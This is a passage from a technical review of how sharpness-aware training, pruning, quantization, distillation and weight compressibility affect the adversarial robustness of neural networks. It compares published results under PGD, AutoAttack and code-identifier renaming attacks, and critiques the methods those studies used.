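The gains were smaller with other architectures. SAM raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 39.6% to 42.0% for a WideResNet and from 21.3% to 24.2% for DeiT, a vision transformer. The ResNet-18 result in that comparison matches the one from SAM's weakest setting, so a larger ρ might have improved these two models more as well.

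Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT, to classify film reviews. SAM reduced the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and of another from 84.1% to 74.5%, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. This is limited evidence about a compressed model, and word-substitution attacks have no equivalent of the 8/255 budget.

### What remains at 8/255

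Neither Wei and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues attacked SAM-trained image classifiers at the standard budget. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, did so with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Their attack was PGD with 100 steps, aimed each time at a chosen wrong class. At 1/255, SAM raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%, which confirms the earlier finding. At larger budgets they found:

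| l-infinity budget | Standard | SAM, ρ = 0.3 | Adversarial training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

The evaluation did not use AutoAttack, but a stronger attack could only lower SAM's 0.6% robust accuracy. Flattening the clean loss gave this network practically no robustness at the standard budget.

### The argument from robust features

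Wei and colleagues explain the small-budget gains with a simplified classification problem, which Zhang and colleagues also use. The label y is +1 or −1. One input feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. A small attack cannot flip it, so they call it robust. Each of the other n features has mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. Together they predict the label well, but an attacker can cancel their signal by shifting each one slightly.

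The classifier adds up the features, giving weight w₁ to the robust one and weight 1 to each of the others. A larger w₁ means that the classifier relies more on the feature that an attacker cannot flip. The value that maximizes clean accuracy is

w₁ = ln( p / (1 − p) ) / 2η

Adversarial training with a budget ε smaller than η raises w₁, because the attacker reduces the signal in every weak feature from η to η − ε. SAM also raises w₁, because accuracy falls more steeply when w₁ is too small than when it is too large. If w₁ may move by up to r in either direction, the safest value is therefore slightly above the optimum.

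But the effect is extremely small. Wei and colleagues estimate that SAM multiplies w₁ by about 1 + ⅔r². In their proof, they replace a factor of exp(−w₁²/2n) with exp(−w₁²). Restoring the original factor gives 1 + r²/(3n), so the increase is 2n times smaller than they estimated. With 100 weak features, η = 0.1 and a robust feature that is right 90% of the time, standard training gives w₁ = 10.99. Adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles it to 21.97, while SAM with r = 1 raises it only to 11.02.

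The corrected result has the same direction, but the effect is too weak to explain an increase from 40% to 56%. The proof also perturbs only w₁, whereas SAM perturbs every weight.

Both papers rely on the parallel between input changes and weight changes in a linear layer. In both, the SAM objective has the maximum inside the average, which would give each image its own weight change, but the usual algorithm applies one change to the whole batch. This difference matters in practice, since Foret and colleagues found that SAM improved clean accuracy more when each processor computed a separate change from its own part of the batch.

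### Is flatness the cause?

Crawford and colleagues tested directly whether SAM teaches a network more robust features. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same method but different random seeds. If an adversarial example also changes the other networks' answers, it has probably altered features that all of them use. If the others are barely affected, the attack has exploited a quirk of one network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug. Their score is near 0 for a bug and around 1 when the four networks' average output changes as much as it would between two clean images of different classes.

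At 1/255, 64.3% of successful attacks on the standard network scored below 0.10, compared with 27.8% for SAM. If every error counts as a successful attack, these low-scoring bugs fell from about 22% of all test images to 6%, which accounts for the whole gain, since the remaining errors rose from 12% to 15%.

They also measured the smallest change that alters the shared features. On CIFAR-10 it averaged about 3.3/255 for both the standard and the SAM network, and 13/255 after adversarial training. Results on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, were similar, with SAM slightly below standard training. This contradicts the robust-feature explanation and explains why SAM's benefit disappears after the first few steps of the budget. However, the method assumes that networks trained from different seeds rely on much the same features, and the CIFAR-10 results cover only one value of ρ.

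Crawford and colleagues attribute the bugs to sharpness because the loss around them is sharp. However, their plots show how the loss changes with the image, not with the weights. They show that SAM removed vulnerabilities around which the loss is sharp with respect to the input, but not that flatness in the weights was responsible.

SAM may have changed the input behaviour through something other than low curvature. To first order, the rise in loss that it penalizes is ρ‖g‖, the radius times the length of the gradient. In the last layer, that gradient is the error in the predicted probabilities multiplied by the features, so training can shrink it by making correct answers more confident or by making the features smaller. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Baek and colleagues that traced SAM's resistance to wrong training labels to its effect on the network's Jacobian,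 the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs, so this particular benefit need not come from low curvature.

Higher confidence could also cause an attack to fail by making its gradients vanish, but this does not seem to explain the results of Zhang and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 with ρ = 0.4, SAM's gain was 17.1 points under PGD and 20.1 under AutoAttack at the same l2 budget. The improvement at small budgets therefore looks real, whatever its cause.

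Robustness at these budgets also depends strongly on ordinary training choices. In the same experiments, switching from Adam to SGD raised AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 13.9% to 31.7%, nearly as large a gain as adding SAM to SGD produced. SGD may find flatter minima than Adam, but the comparison reports only accuracies and does not test this. Wu and colleagues also found that AWP left the shallow layers' weights largely unchanged but made those in the deeper layers smaller, so even its gains under AutoAttack come from networks that differ in more than flatness.

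## Robustness measured after pruning, quantization and distillation

Published measurements disagree about how much adversarial robustness survives compression. A 2023 review by Pavlitska and colleagues found studies in which pruning or quantization made networks easier to attack, and others in which it made them harder to attack. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in whether researchers trained the network normally or adversarially, which attack they used, and whether they retrained the network after compressing it. None of the results below includes a flatness measurement, so they show what a flatness measure would have to predict but can't establish whether it would predict it.

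### Normally trained networks have little to lose

A normally trained network has almost no robust accuracy at the standard budget of 8/255, and compression does not make it robust. In *An Empirical Study of the Influence of Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Thorsteinsson, Henriksen and colleagues (2024) compressed a ResNet-18 that correctly classified 88.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images but only 0.05% of attacked ones. Robust accuracy was 0.00% after they removed the filters with the smallest weights and 0.09% after 8-bit quantization.

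Claims that pruning helps or hurts such networks therefore come from smaller budgets or weaker attacks. Among the studies in the review, Guo and colleagues (2018) found that pruned networks resisted FGSM and several other attacks better than the originals, up to a certain sparsity. *Model Compression with Adversarial Robustness* (Gui, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same pattern, with networks becoming more fragile once fewer than about 5% of the weights remain. Jordao and Pedrini (2021) also reported gains under FGSM. But Wang and colleagues (2018, unpublished) found that pruning made networks less robust to FGSM, and that PGD defeated both pruned and original networks. Neither of the studies with positive results used PGD.

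Both of those studies also retrained their networks after pruning, and Jordao and Pedrini used augmented images to do so. The extra training could account for some of the gain. Shen, Edalati and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices*, provide a good illustration of this problem. They took five ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, trained them to recognize office objects in product photographs, removed filters and retrained them. They then ran seven attacks at two strengths. Even the stronger PGD setting allowed a change of only 0.004 per pixel value, or about 1/255. Average accuracy over the seven stronger attacks was as follows:

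| Network | Before pruning | After pruning | Weights removed | Initial learning rate in retraining |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 22.3% | 35.4% | 60% | 0.001 |
| ResNet-34 | 26.5% | 49.1% | 47% | 0.001 |
| ResNet-101 | 30.3% | 53.9% | 45% | 0.001 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% | 16.8% | 53% | 0.0001 |
| ResNet-152 | 32.9% | 22.5% | 60% | 0.0001 |

Shen and colleagues suggest that pruning failed to help ResNet-152 because the network is so large and lost so many weights. However, the three networks that improved are also the three they retrained at the higher learning rate, while all five original networks had trained at the lower one. The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because a ResNet-50 that lost only 10% of its weights gained about ten points at the lower rate. Still, these results are weak evidence that removing weights improves robustness, especially because the test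 set had only about 280 images.

A different attack procedure can make pruning look harmless. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness of Compressed Deep Learning Models*, Vora, Patwari and colleagues (2023) tested pruned models on adversarial images made for the normally trained base models. They found comparable robustness and concluded that compression does not undermine it. This test is reasonable if the attacker has only the original model, but an attacker who has the pruned model can search for that model's own weak points, which a transferred attack does not target. Ye and colleagues (2019) even found pruned networks more robust than the originals to transferred attacks.

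### Pruning adversarially trained networks

The best measurements of how much robustness adversarially trained networks lose when pruned come from *Adversarial Pruning* (Piras, Pintor and colleagues, 2024), a survey that predates S2AP and has the same lead author. It covers 26 pruning methods designed to preserve robustness. Only nine had been tested with AutoAttack in their original papers, partly because some methods are older than the attack. Piras and colleagues used the 11 methods with usable code to prune ResNet-18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, then ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the whole test set.

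The table shows clean and robust accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 after pruning by four methods that remove individual weights. HARP and HYDRA learn importance scores from adversarial examples. RADMM shrinks the less useful weights during adversarial training and then removes the smallest ones. PwoA prunes in a similar way but retrains the pruned network by distillation from the dense robust network.

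| Method | Dense network | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HARP | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.4% / 45.4% | 83.4% / 45.7% | 83.1% / 45.5% |
| HYDRA | 79.3% / 46.9% | 76.7% / 43.3% | 76.2% / 42.5% | 72.2% / 38.8% |
| RADMM | 79.1% / 44.4% | 80.5% / 43.7% | 79.3% / 42.6% | 71.2% / 37.2% |
| PwoA | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.3% / 45.4% | 82.6% / 41.3% | 76.3% / 29.0% |

All four methods reduced robust accuracy, but at 90% sparsity the loss was only 0.7 to 4.1 points. Clean accuracy did not predict this loss well. HARP's network gained clean accuracy at every sparsity while losing about four points of robust accuracy. At 99% sparsity, PwoA's network had lost 5 points of clean accuracy and more than 20 points of robust accuracy. This agrees with the most consistent finding in the review by Pavlitska and colleagues, that robustness falls before clean accuracy once compression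 passes a critical level.

HARP and PwoA started from the same dense network, yet at 99% sparsity their robust accuracies differed by more than 16 points. A flatness score computed before pruning would be the same for both, so it could not predict this difference. Flatness might still predict which of several networks stays most robust under a single pruning method, but nobody can test that by pooling results from different methods.

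Much of the difference between methods seems to come from how they distribute pruning across layers. HARP and FlyingBird, which both optimize each layer's sparsity, were the only methods to keep more than 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on CIFAR-10. LAMP, a simple rule for choosing how many weights to remove from each layer, takes less computation and also helps. When the smallest weights were removed from ResNet-18, using LAMP raised robust accuracy at 99% sparsity from 30.0% to 37.0%, which was higher than five of the ten specialized methods. Two of those five, MAD and RST, scored about 5 and 15 points lower in the benchmark than in their original papers, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

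Removing whole filters usually reduces robust accuracy more than removing individual weights. At 90% sparsity, HARP's ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 41.6% after filter pruning and 45.4% after weight pruning. The TwinRep method was an exception, with 44.3% after filter pruning and 42.9% after weight pruning.

On SVHN, some pruned networks were more robust than the dense ones. With HARP, ResNet-18's robustness rose from 42.1% to 45.4% at 90% sparsity and 46.0% at 95%, then fell to 34.4% at 99%. The pruned networks had a second round of adversarial training that the dense ones did not, so the gain may not come from having fewer weights. Piras and colleagues also had trouble training several of the methods on SVHN and base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

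### Attacks strong enough to show the loss

A weak attack can hide losses this small. For several methods, Piras and colleagues found that the PGD results in the original papers were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher than their own AutoAttack results at the same or a similar sparsity. For instance, TwinRep's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity fell from a reported 49.3% to 42.9%. Some of the gap may come from retraining the models rather than from the stronger attack. Even so, six points is more than any of the four methods in the table lost at 90% sparsity, so comparing a dense network under AutoAttack with a pruned one under PGD could easily make it look as if pruning had improved robustness.

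Which network is most robust also depends on the size of the budget. Piras and colleagues plotted robust accuracy at every budget, using a different attack that searches for the smallest harmful change to each image. HARP's networks were the most robust against small changes, and HYDRA's against large ones. FlyingBird's typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255. A ranking by flatness that was correct at one budget would therefore be at least partly wrong at another.

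Some studies compare a pruned network with a small network of the same size instead of the dense original. Ye and colleagues found that pruned networks could be both accurate and robust, while equally small networks adversarially trained from scratch could not. Sehwag and colleagues, who introduced HYDRA, also found pruned networks significantly more robust than compact ones of comparable size. These findings are consistent with the losses in the benchmark, because a pruned network can be less robust than the large network it came from but more robust than a small one. The findings are a good reason to prune a large robust network instead of training a small one, but they don't show that pruning adds robustness.

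Gui and colleagues compress the network during adversarial training. They write each weight matrix as UV + C, a factorization plus a correction, and limit both the total number of non-zero entries in the three matrices and the number of distinct non-zero values in each. Training minimizes the robust loss within these limits, and they report a better balance of size, accuracy and robustness than from applying the steps one after another. Compressing during training makes it harder to test whether flatness before compression predicts the outcome, because there is no finished uncompressed network to measure.

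### What retraining restores and destroys

Retraining can change robustness much more than compression does. Thorsteinsson and colleagues started with a normally trained and an adversarially trained ResNet-18, compressed both, and then either left them alone or fine-tuned them on ordinary or attacked images. Adversarial fine-tuning lasted only three epochs. Robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 were:

| Original training and compression | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
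|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal, pruned | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Normal, 8-bit | 0.1% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Adversarial, pruned | 35.3% | 3.3% | 57.1% |
| Adversarial, 8-bit | 58.1% | 4.0% | 57.2% |

The adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 57% before compression. Filter pruning lowered this by more than 20 points, while 8-bit quantization made no clear difference. Fine-tuning on clean images, a routine step after pruning, then removed nearly all the remaining robustness, although it raised clean accuracy to about 90%. A study that fine-tuned a pruned robust network only on clean images would therefore greatly exaggerate the damage from pruning.

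After adversarial fine-tuning, the two pruned networks reached 57.0% and 57.1% robust accuracy, even though one had started with no robustness. The original training hardly mattered, so an experiment like this leaves almost no difference in robustness for the original network's flatness to predict. A test of whether flatness predicts surviving robustness should therefore measure robust accuracy immediately after compression as well as after retraining.

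Factorization gave similar results. Thorsteinsson and colleagues factorized an eight-layer network at a 50% compression ratio, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. The robust accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from 82.5% to 24.1%, and its clean accuracy fell to 30.8%. Adversarial fine-tuning raised its robust accuracy to 76.2% and its clean accuracy to 81.8%. The normally trained version ended up almost as robust, at 75.4%.

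Thorsteinsson and colleagues conclude that compressing a normal network and then adversarially fine-tuning it can replace full adversarial training. They estimate that on CIFAR-10 the fine-tuning takes about 10 minutes, compared with 118 minutes for full adversarial training. But the ResNet-18 figures come from 20-step PGD. In larger experiments with stronger attacks, some of the adversarially trained networks used as baselines were weak, so matching them shows little. A WideResNet trained for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of 20.0% in the main results and 15.9% in what the paper presents as the complete version of the same results. By comparison, the dense ResNet-18s in the pruning benchmark reached 43.5% to 49.5%.

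The SVHN results are more convincing because the two sets of figures agree and the uncompressed WideResNet had a reasonable robust accuracy of 38.4%. With adversarial fine-tuning, networks that started from normal training reached 38.8% after 8-bit quantization and 35.5% after 80% pruning.

### When quantization hides the gradient

Quantization can make a network look robust by removing the usable gradient that an attack needs to find adversarial images, even though those images still exist. This effect is known as gradient masking. Suppose a network rounds an internal value to the nearest multiple of 0.1. Changing the image so that the value moves from 0.52 to 0.54 has no effect, because both round to 0.5. The derivative is therefore zero, which gives a gradient-based attack no direction to follow. But moving the value to 0.56 changes the rounded value to 0.6 and may change the network's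 answer.

This problem arises when the network rounds its activations, the values that pass from layer to layer, as well as its weights, as most 8-bit schemes do for speed. Rounding only the weights does not cause it, because the network's output still varies smoothly with the image.

Shen and colleagues' results appear to show that 8-bit quantization makes networks much more robust. They rounded both weights and activations to 8 bits, without retraining. A strong version of the C&W attack reduced the original ResNet-18's accuracy from 88.6% to 0.00%, but reduced the quantized version's only from 88.3% to 87.9%.

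Several details suggest that the attack was not working on the quantized network. Its accuracy was exactly 87.90% under C&W at both strengths, although one allowed a change ten times as large as the other. It was also 87.90% under both strengths of EAD, a related gradient-based attack. The quantized ResNet-50 was slightly more accurate under these attacks (87.5% to 88.3%) than on clean images (87.2%). Shen and colleagues left out PGD and most of the other attacks because their quantization software could not compute gradients, but C&W and EAD need gradients too.

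They also tried an attack that needs no gradients, which adds random black and white pixels until the network makes a mistake. At its stronger setting, quantization raised accuracy for two of the five networks and lowered it for three:

| Network | Full precision | 8-bit |
|---|---:|---:|
| ResNet-18 | 31.7% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.9% | 47.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 42.4% | 58.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 64.4% | 61.9% |
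| ResNet-152 | 65.1% | 58.7% |

Shen and colleagues attribute the results under C&W and EAD to gradient masking and note that other attacks can get around it. They still recommend quantization as a reliable way to achieve robustness. The adversarial results do not justify that recommendation, though quantization's good performance on photographs from other sources may justify part of it.

To get around masking, an attacker can use a straight-through estimator, which computes gradients as if there were no rounding. An attacker can also make adversarial images on the full-precision model and transfer them to the quantized one, which should work well if the two models are similar. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, would also help, but Thorsteinsson and colleagues left it out of their larger experiments and used only the two PGD variants. This casts doubt on one of their stranger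 results. On SVHN, normally trained WideResNets with ordinary fine-tuning after quantization had a robust accuracy of 2.6% at 8 bits and 10.6% at 4 bits, while clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 82.3%. Coarser rounding might have made the network slightly more robust, but it might also have hidden more of the gradient.

Earlier findings on quantization are mixed, and gradient masking may partly explain why. Galloway and colleagues (2017) found that networks with weights and activations of only +1 or −1 were slightly more robust to some attacks, but Shen and colleagues cite the same work as evidence of gradient masking. Rakin and colleagues (2018) reported gains from combining activations of one to three bits with adversarial training. Lin and colleagues (2019), however, found ordinary quantized networks less robust than full-precision ones, and Shen and colleagues add that robustness improved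 against attacks that made small changes but worsened against those that made large ones. Gorsline and colleagues found that quantizing the weights made no difference once an FGSM attack exceeded a critical strength.

Rounding an adversarially trained network's weights to 8 bits probably has little effect on its robustness, because the weights move only slightly. Thorsteinsson and colleagues found this on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST without retraining. Their evidence comes only from PGD attacks, though, so gradient masking could be hiding a real loss of robustness.

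### Distilled students, from best to worst

Studies of distillation disagree about which compression method produces the most robust networks. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, distilled networks did much better than pruned ones. An ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 22.3% over the seven stronger attacks, while ResNet-18 students of three different teachers averaged 65.9% to 70.6%. Under PGD at about 1/255, the ordinary ResNet-18 scored 1.8% and the students scored 58.7% to 65.5%.

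The students can't simply have inherited this robustness, because their teachers averaged only 22% to 33%. One possible explanation is again a difference in training. The students trained with strong weight decay and a different learning-rate schedule, while the description of the original networks' training mentions no weight decay. Another is the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax, which Shen and colleagues set to 10 when matching student to teacher. At the normal temperature of 1, a student trained this way may be so confident that PGD's gradients vanish. But the students also did better under C&W and the random-pixel attack, so vanishing gradients are unlikely to explain the whole gain. The study did not test robustness at 8/255.

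*Model Compression vs. Adversarial Robustness* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) reports that distilled models were the least robust of the compressed models. The study tested CodeBERT, CodeGPT and PLBART, three transformer language models for program code, on detecting duplicated code, detecting security vulnerabilities and summarizing code. Its four attacks rename variables and other identifiers without changing what the program does. In one example, renaming two identifiers changed CodeBERT's prediction of whether a piece of code was vulnerable. The attacks use only the model's outputs, so hidden gradients cannot protect the compressed models.

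Awal and colleagues chose the pruned and quantized versions that best balanced size and accuracy, allowing an accuracy loss of at most 5%. For CodeBERT, this meant pruning 40% to 45% of the weights, without retraining afterwards. At detecting duplicated code, the original CodeBERT was 96% accurate, the pruned version 93%, and the quantized and distilled versions 96%. Under attack, the compressed models were easier to fool than the originals in nearly every comparison. The distilled models lost the most robustness, even though the distilled CodeBERT had lost no clean accuracy on either detection task.

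The two kinds of student differ in several ways that could explain the opposite results. Shen and colleagues' students were standard ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet, and the smallest had about a fifth as many weights as its teacher. Awal and colleagues used Compressor, which searches for a much smaller architecture and then trains it on the teacher's outputs. Its developers had used it to shrink CodeBERT from 476 MB to 3 MB, although Awal and colleagues kept the full vocabulary, which takes more space. They suggest that distillation may lose fine details of the teacher's decision boundaries. Attackers look for inputs near these boundaries, so losing the details can make a student less robust without reducing its clean accuracy if few ordinary examples lie there.

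## Why compressible networks can be easier to attack

Some of the vulnerability of compressed networks may come from the same property that makes them easy to compress. In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025) argue that a network is compressible when a few parts of each layer dominate the rest, and that an attacker can exploit those parts. Their argument concerns how much the layers can magnify a change in the input, not flatness, and the sharpness measure κ leaves out this magnification.

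### A few dominant parts

Barsbey and colleagues define compressibility for any list of numbers θ. Let θₖ be the same list with its k largest entries kept and the others set to zero. The list is (q, k, ε)-compressible if

‖θ − θₖ‖_q / ‖θ‖_q ≤ ε

With q = 1, the norm is the sum of absolute values, so ε is the share of that sum in the discarded entries. The spread β measures how unequal the k remaining entries are, with the k-th largest equal to (1 − β) times the largest. For example, keeping only the two largest entries of (10, 2, 1, 1) or (6, 6, 1, 1) discards a seventh of the sum, but the spreads are 0.8 and 0, respectively.

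The definition applies to two lists for each layer. The first contains the total absolute weight going into each unit. If a few units dominate this list, the layer has neuron compressibility, and engineers can delete the other units. The second contains the singular values of the layer's weight matrix, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches or shrinks an input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. If a few singular values dominate, the layer has spectral compressibility, and a low-rank factorization approximates the matrix well.

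The largest singular value of a matrix, called its spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix can magnify a change in its input. The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the weights. It is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, or equivalently of the squared singular values.

An example that is not from the paper shows why concentration matters. An "even" 100-by-100 matrix has 100 singular values of 1, and a "concentrated" one has four singular values of 5 and 96 of 0. Both have a Frobenius norm of 10, because their squared singular values sum to 100 (100 × 1² and 4 × 5²). The concentrated matrix can be compressed to rank 4 without error, but it can make an input change five times as large, while the even matrix never enlarges one.

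The attack also has to change the output by a large amount relative to the length of the clean image's output. Suppose a clean image has a component of 1 along each of the 100 directions, so its length is 10. Both matrices map it to a vector of length 10. An attack of length 0.5 can then move the even matrix's output by 5% of its length and the concentrated matrix's output by 25%. But if a clean image of the same length lay entirely within the four large directions, the concentrated matrix would stretch it to length 50, and the attack could move the output by only 5% of its length. Concentration therefore helps an attacker only if clean images lie partly outside the large directions.

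Neuron compressibility has a similar effect on l-infinity attacks. If every input can change by up to δ, a unit's output can change by at most δ times the sum of its absolute weights. A 100-by-100 matrix filled with 0.1s has a Frobenius norm of 10, and each row sums to 10. A matrix with four rows of 0.5s and 96 rows of zeros has the same Frobenius norm, but each of its four nonzero rows sums to 50.

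### From layers to the whole network

Doubling all the weights in a layer doubles its norms but leaves its compressibility unchanged. Barsbey and colleagues therefore split their bound into a structure term and a scale term. For a layer with h units, whose singular values have compressibility ε and spread β at a given k,

‖W‖₂ ≤ [ (1 − ε) / (1 − β) ] · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm and ‖W‖_F the Frobenius norm. For the even matrix with k = 100, the bound is exactly 1. For the concentrated matrix with k = 4 it is 25, five times the true value.

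The l-infinity bound has the same form, but it falls when the weights within each row are sparse. A row of 100 weights of 0.1 and a row with a single weight of 1 both have Euclidean length 1, but the absolute values of the weights sum to 10 in the first row and 1 in the second. So deleting scattered weights can help against l-infinity attacks, even though concentrating weight in a few units reduces robustness.

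An upper bound that rises with compressibility doesn't prove that the norm itself rises. The paper's appendix has a lower bound that does:

‖W‖₂ ≥ √( (1 − hε²) / k ) · ‖W‖_F

This gives exactly 1 for the even matrix and 5 for the concentrated one. However, it is informative only when ε is below 1/√h (about 2% for a layer of 2,000 units), so it covers only layers that are almost exactly low-rank.

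Multiplying the layers' norms gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the network, because a ReLU never magnifies a difference. Four concentrated layers in a row could magnify a change up to 5⁴ = 625 times. But that requires each layer's magnified output to point in a direction that the next layer also magnifies. If it points in a direction that the next layer multiplies by zero, the attack has no effect. Barsbey and colleagues therefore add alignment factors of at most 1 that measure how well the dominant directions of neighbouring layers line up. For a two-class classifier with last-layer weights c, they obtain

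robust loss ≤ clean loss + δ · L · ‖c‖

where δ is the attack budget and L is the bound on the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers.

The bound was tested on small networks that separate the MNIST digits 0–4 from 5–9, with layers of varying rank. It had a correlation of 0.947 with the actual gap between robust and clean loss, but was about ten times too large. It therefore ranks these networks well but would be a poor guarantee.

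Like the flatness-based bound, this one is about loss, which rescaling the weights can change without changing any predictions. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) starts from an older result that avoids this problem. In that result, an attack cannot change a prediction unless it is larger than the logit margin divided by the margin's Lipschitz constant. Rescaling the network changes both by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same.

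### Becoming compressible and being compressed

Setting a layer's small singular values to zero leaves the largest one unchanged, and deleting the units with the least weight leaves the largest row sum unchanged. Neither cut can therefore raise the layer's norm, and in this account the risk arises earlier, when training concentrates the weights. Cutting can still make the whole network more sensitive if it removes one of two units that carry the same signal with opposite signs, because the remaining signal is no longer canceled out.

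In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) trained LeNet5 on MNIST with three low-rank methods that each removed 80% of the parameters. During training, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value rose sharply in the low-rank layers but only moderately in the full-rank network. They suggest that the remaining singular values grow to compensate for the missing parameters.

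For this reason, Barsbey and colleagues mostly compare networks that are compressible but not yet compressed. In one experiment, they pruned filters from two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, one of which they had regularized to be compressible. The ordinary network lost clean and robust accuracy quickly as pruning increased, while the compressible one lost it considerably more slowly. But no pruned network outperformed the unpruned ordinary network.

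If the definition is applied to singular values with q = 2, ε equals the distance truncation moves the layer, as a fraction of the layer's Frobenius norm. A compressible network can therefore keep its robustness even if the loss around its weights is sharp, because compression barely moves them. This makes it harder to tell whether flatness predicts how much robustness survives.

### What the experiments found

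Barsbey and colleagues first trained a network with one hidden layer of 400 units on MNIST. They penalized the sum of the layer's singular values, which encourages a few to dominate, and rescaled the layer to a fixed Frobenius norm at every step. As the penalty increased, the network tolerated more truncation, but its robust accuracy fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant singular directions and caused larger relative changes in the hidden layer.

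In a similar network trained on CIFAR-10, attacks on 100 images used all of the top 20 directions without the penalty but concentrated on a few with it. For one image, PGD settled on the top direction within six steps. An attack that uses only the network's outputs also found such directions, after about 200 steps.

The main experiments used AutoPGD, the improved version of PGD in AutoAttack. The attack budgets were 8/255 or an l2 length of 0.5 for networks with full adversarial training, and a quarter of those values for the others. In fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy fell as compressibility increased, whether it came from low-rank layers or from group lasso, a penalty that pushes whole rows towards zero. ResNet-18, VGG16, a WideResNet and vision transformers gave similar results, although slight neuron compressibility made the ResNet-18 and the WideResNet a little more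 robust. In the ResNet-18 tests, AutoAttack and Square Attack showed the same pattern as AutoPGD.

The appendix gives exact figures for two publicly available transformers, already pretrained on ImageNet, that Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned with an increasingly strong row penalty, ViT on CIFAR-10 and Swin on SVHN:

| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
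|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.005 | 92.1% | 36.9% | 88.7% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are especially clear because robust accuracy fell by 30 points while clean accuracy fell by only 1.4, too little for a general loss of accuracy to explain the drop in robustness.

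Adversarial training made the networks more robust, but the compressible ones remained less robust than the others. Barsbey and colleagues say the effect doesn't depend on the attack budget, but the table they cite varies the share of attacked images in training, not compressibility. Better evidence is that the effect appeared at the reduced budgets and, after adversarial training, at 8/255.

The weakness also carried over to new tasks. ResNet-18s were trained on CIFAR-100 with different row penalties, then frozen except for the last layer, which was replaced and trained for CIFAR-10. The more compressible the original network was, the less robust the new classifier was. Fine-tuning CLIP on captioned photographs with a row penalty also made it easier to attack on ImageNet, which was not part of the fine-tuning data.

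If a network is sensitive to the same few directions for every image, one perturbation, called a universal adversarial example, should work against many images. Barsbey and colleagues compared raising a network's compressibility at a fixed Frobenius norm with raising the Frobenius norm and leaving out the row penalty. Both made the networks easier to attack with a separate perturbation for each image, but only raising compressibility made them vulnerable to universal ones. In the reverse experiment, training against universal perturbations reduced the spread among the dominant filters much more than ordinary adversarial training did. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because a general decline in robustness wouldn't explain the difference.

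### When low rank helps

Earlier experiments found the opposite effect. Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported that adversarial training makes weight matrices both sparser and closer to low-rank. When they encouraged these properties without adversarial training, by penalizing the singular values and the absolute values of the weights, the networks became significantly more robust, though not as robust as with adversarial training.

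Scale probably explains part of the conflict. A penalty on the singular values both concentrates and shrinks them, and Langenberg and colleagues allow both effects. Barsbey and colleagues remove the shrinkage by fixing the Frobenius norm or by penalizing a ratio that doesn't depend on scale. When they used ordinary group lasso, which also shrinks the weights, robustness rose slightly under a very weak penalty and fell under stronger ones. A penalty on individual weights could offset the harm from neuron compressibility, as the l-infinity bound predicts, but not the harm from spectral compressibility.

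Low rank can also improve robustness by removing directions that only an attacker would use. For linear classifiers, Langenberg and colleagues prove that if all the data lie in a small subspace, projecting the classifier onto that subspace leaves its clean accuracy unchanged and, under a sparsity condition, cannot make it less robust to l-infinity attacks. In the two-matrix example, this is the case where clean images lie entirely within the four large directions. Whether low rank helps or hurts therefore depends on how the retained directions relate to the data.

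The kind of robustness also matters. In Barsbey and colleagues' MNIST experiments, increasing the learning rate made networks more robust to attacks at first, but the benefit disappeared once row compressibility started to rise. A companion paper, *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), found that large learning rates improved both compressibility and robustness to misleading patterns in the training data, such as a background that usually appears with one class. This result provides little evidence about robustness to attacks.

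### Sparsity and condition numbers

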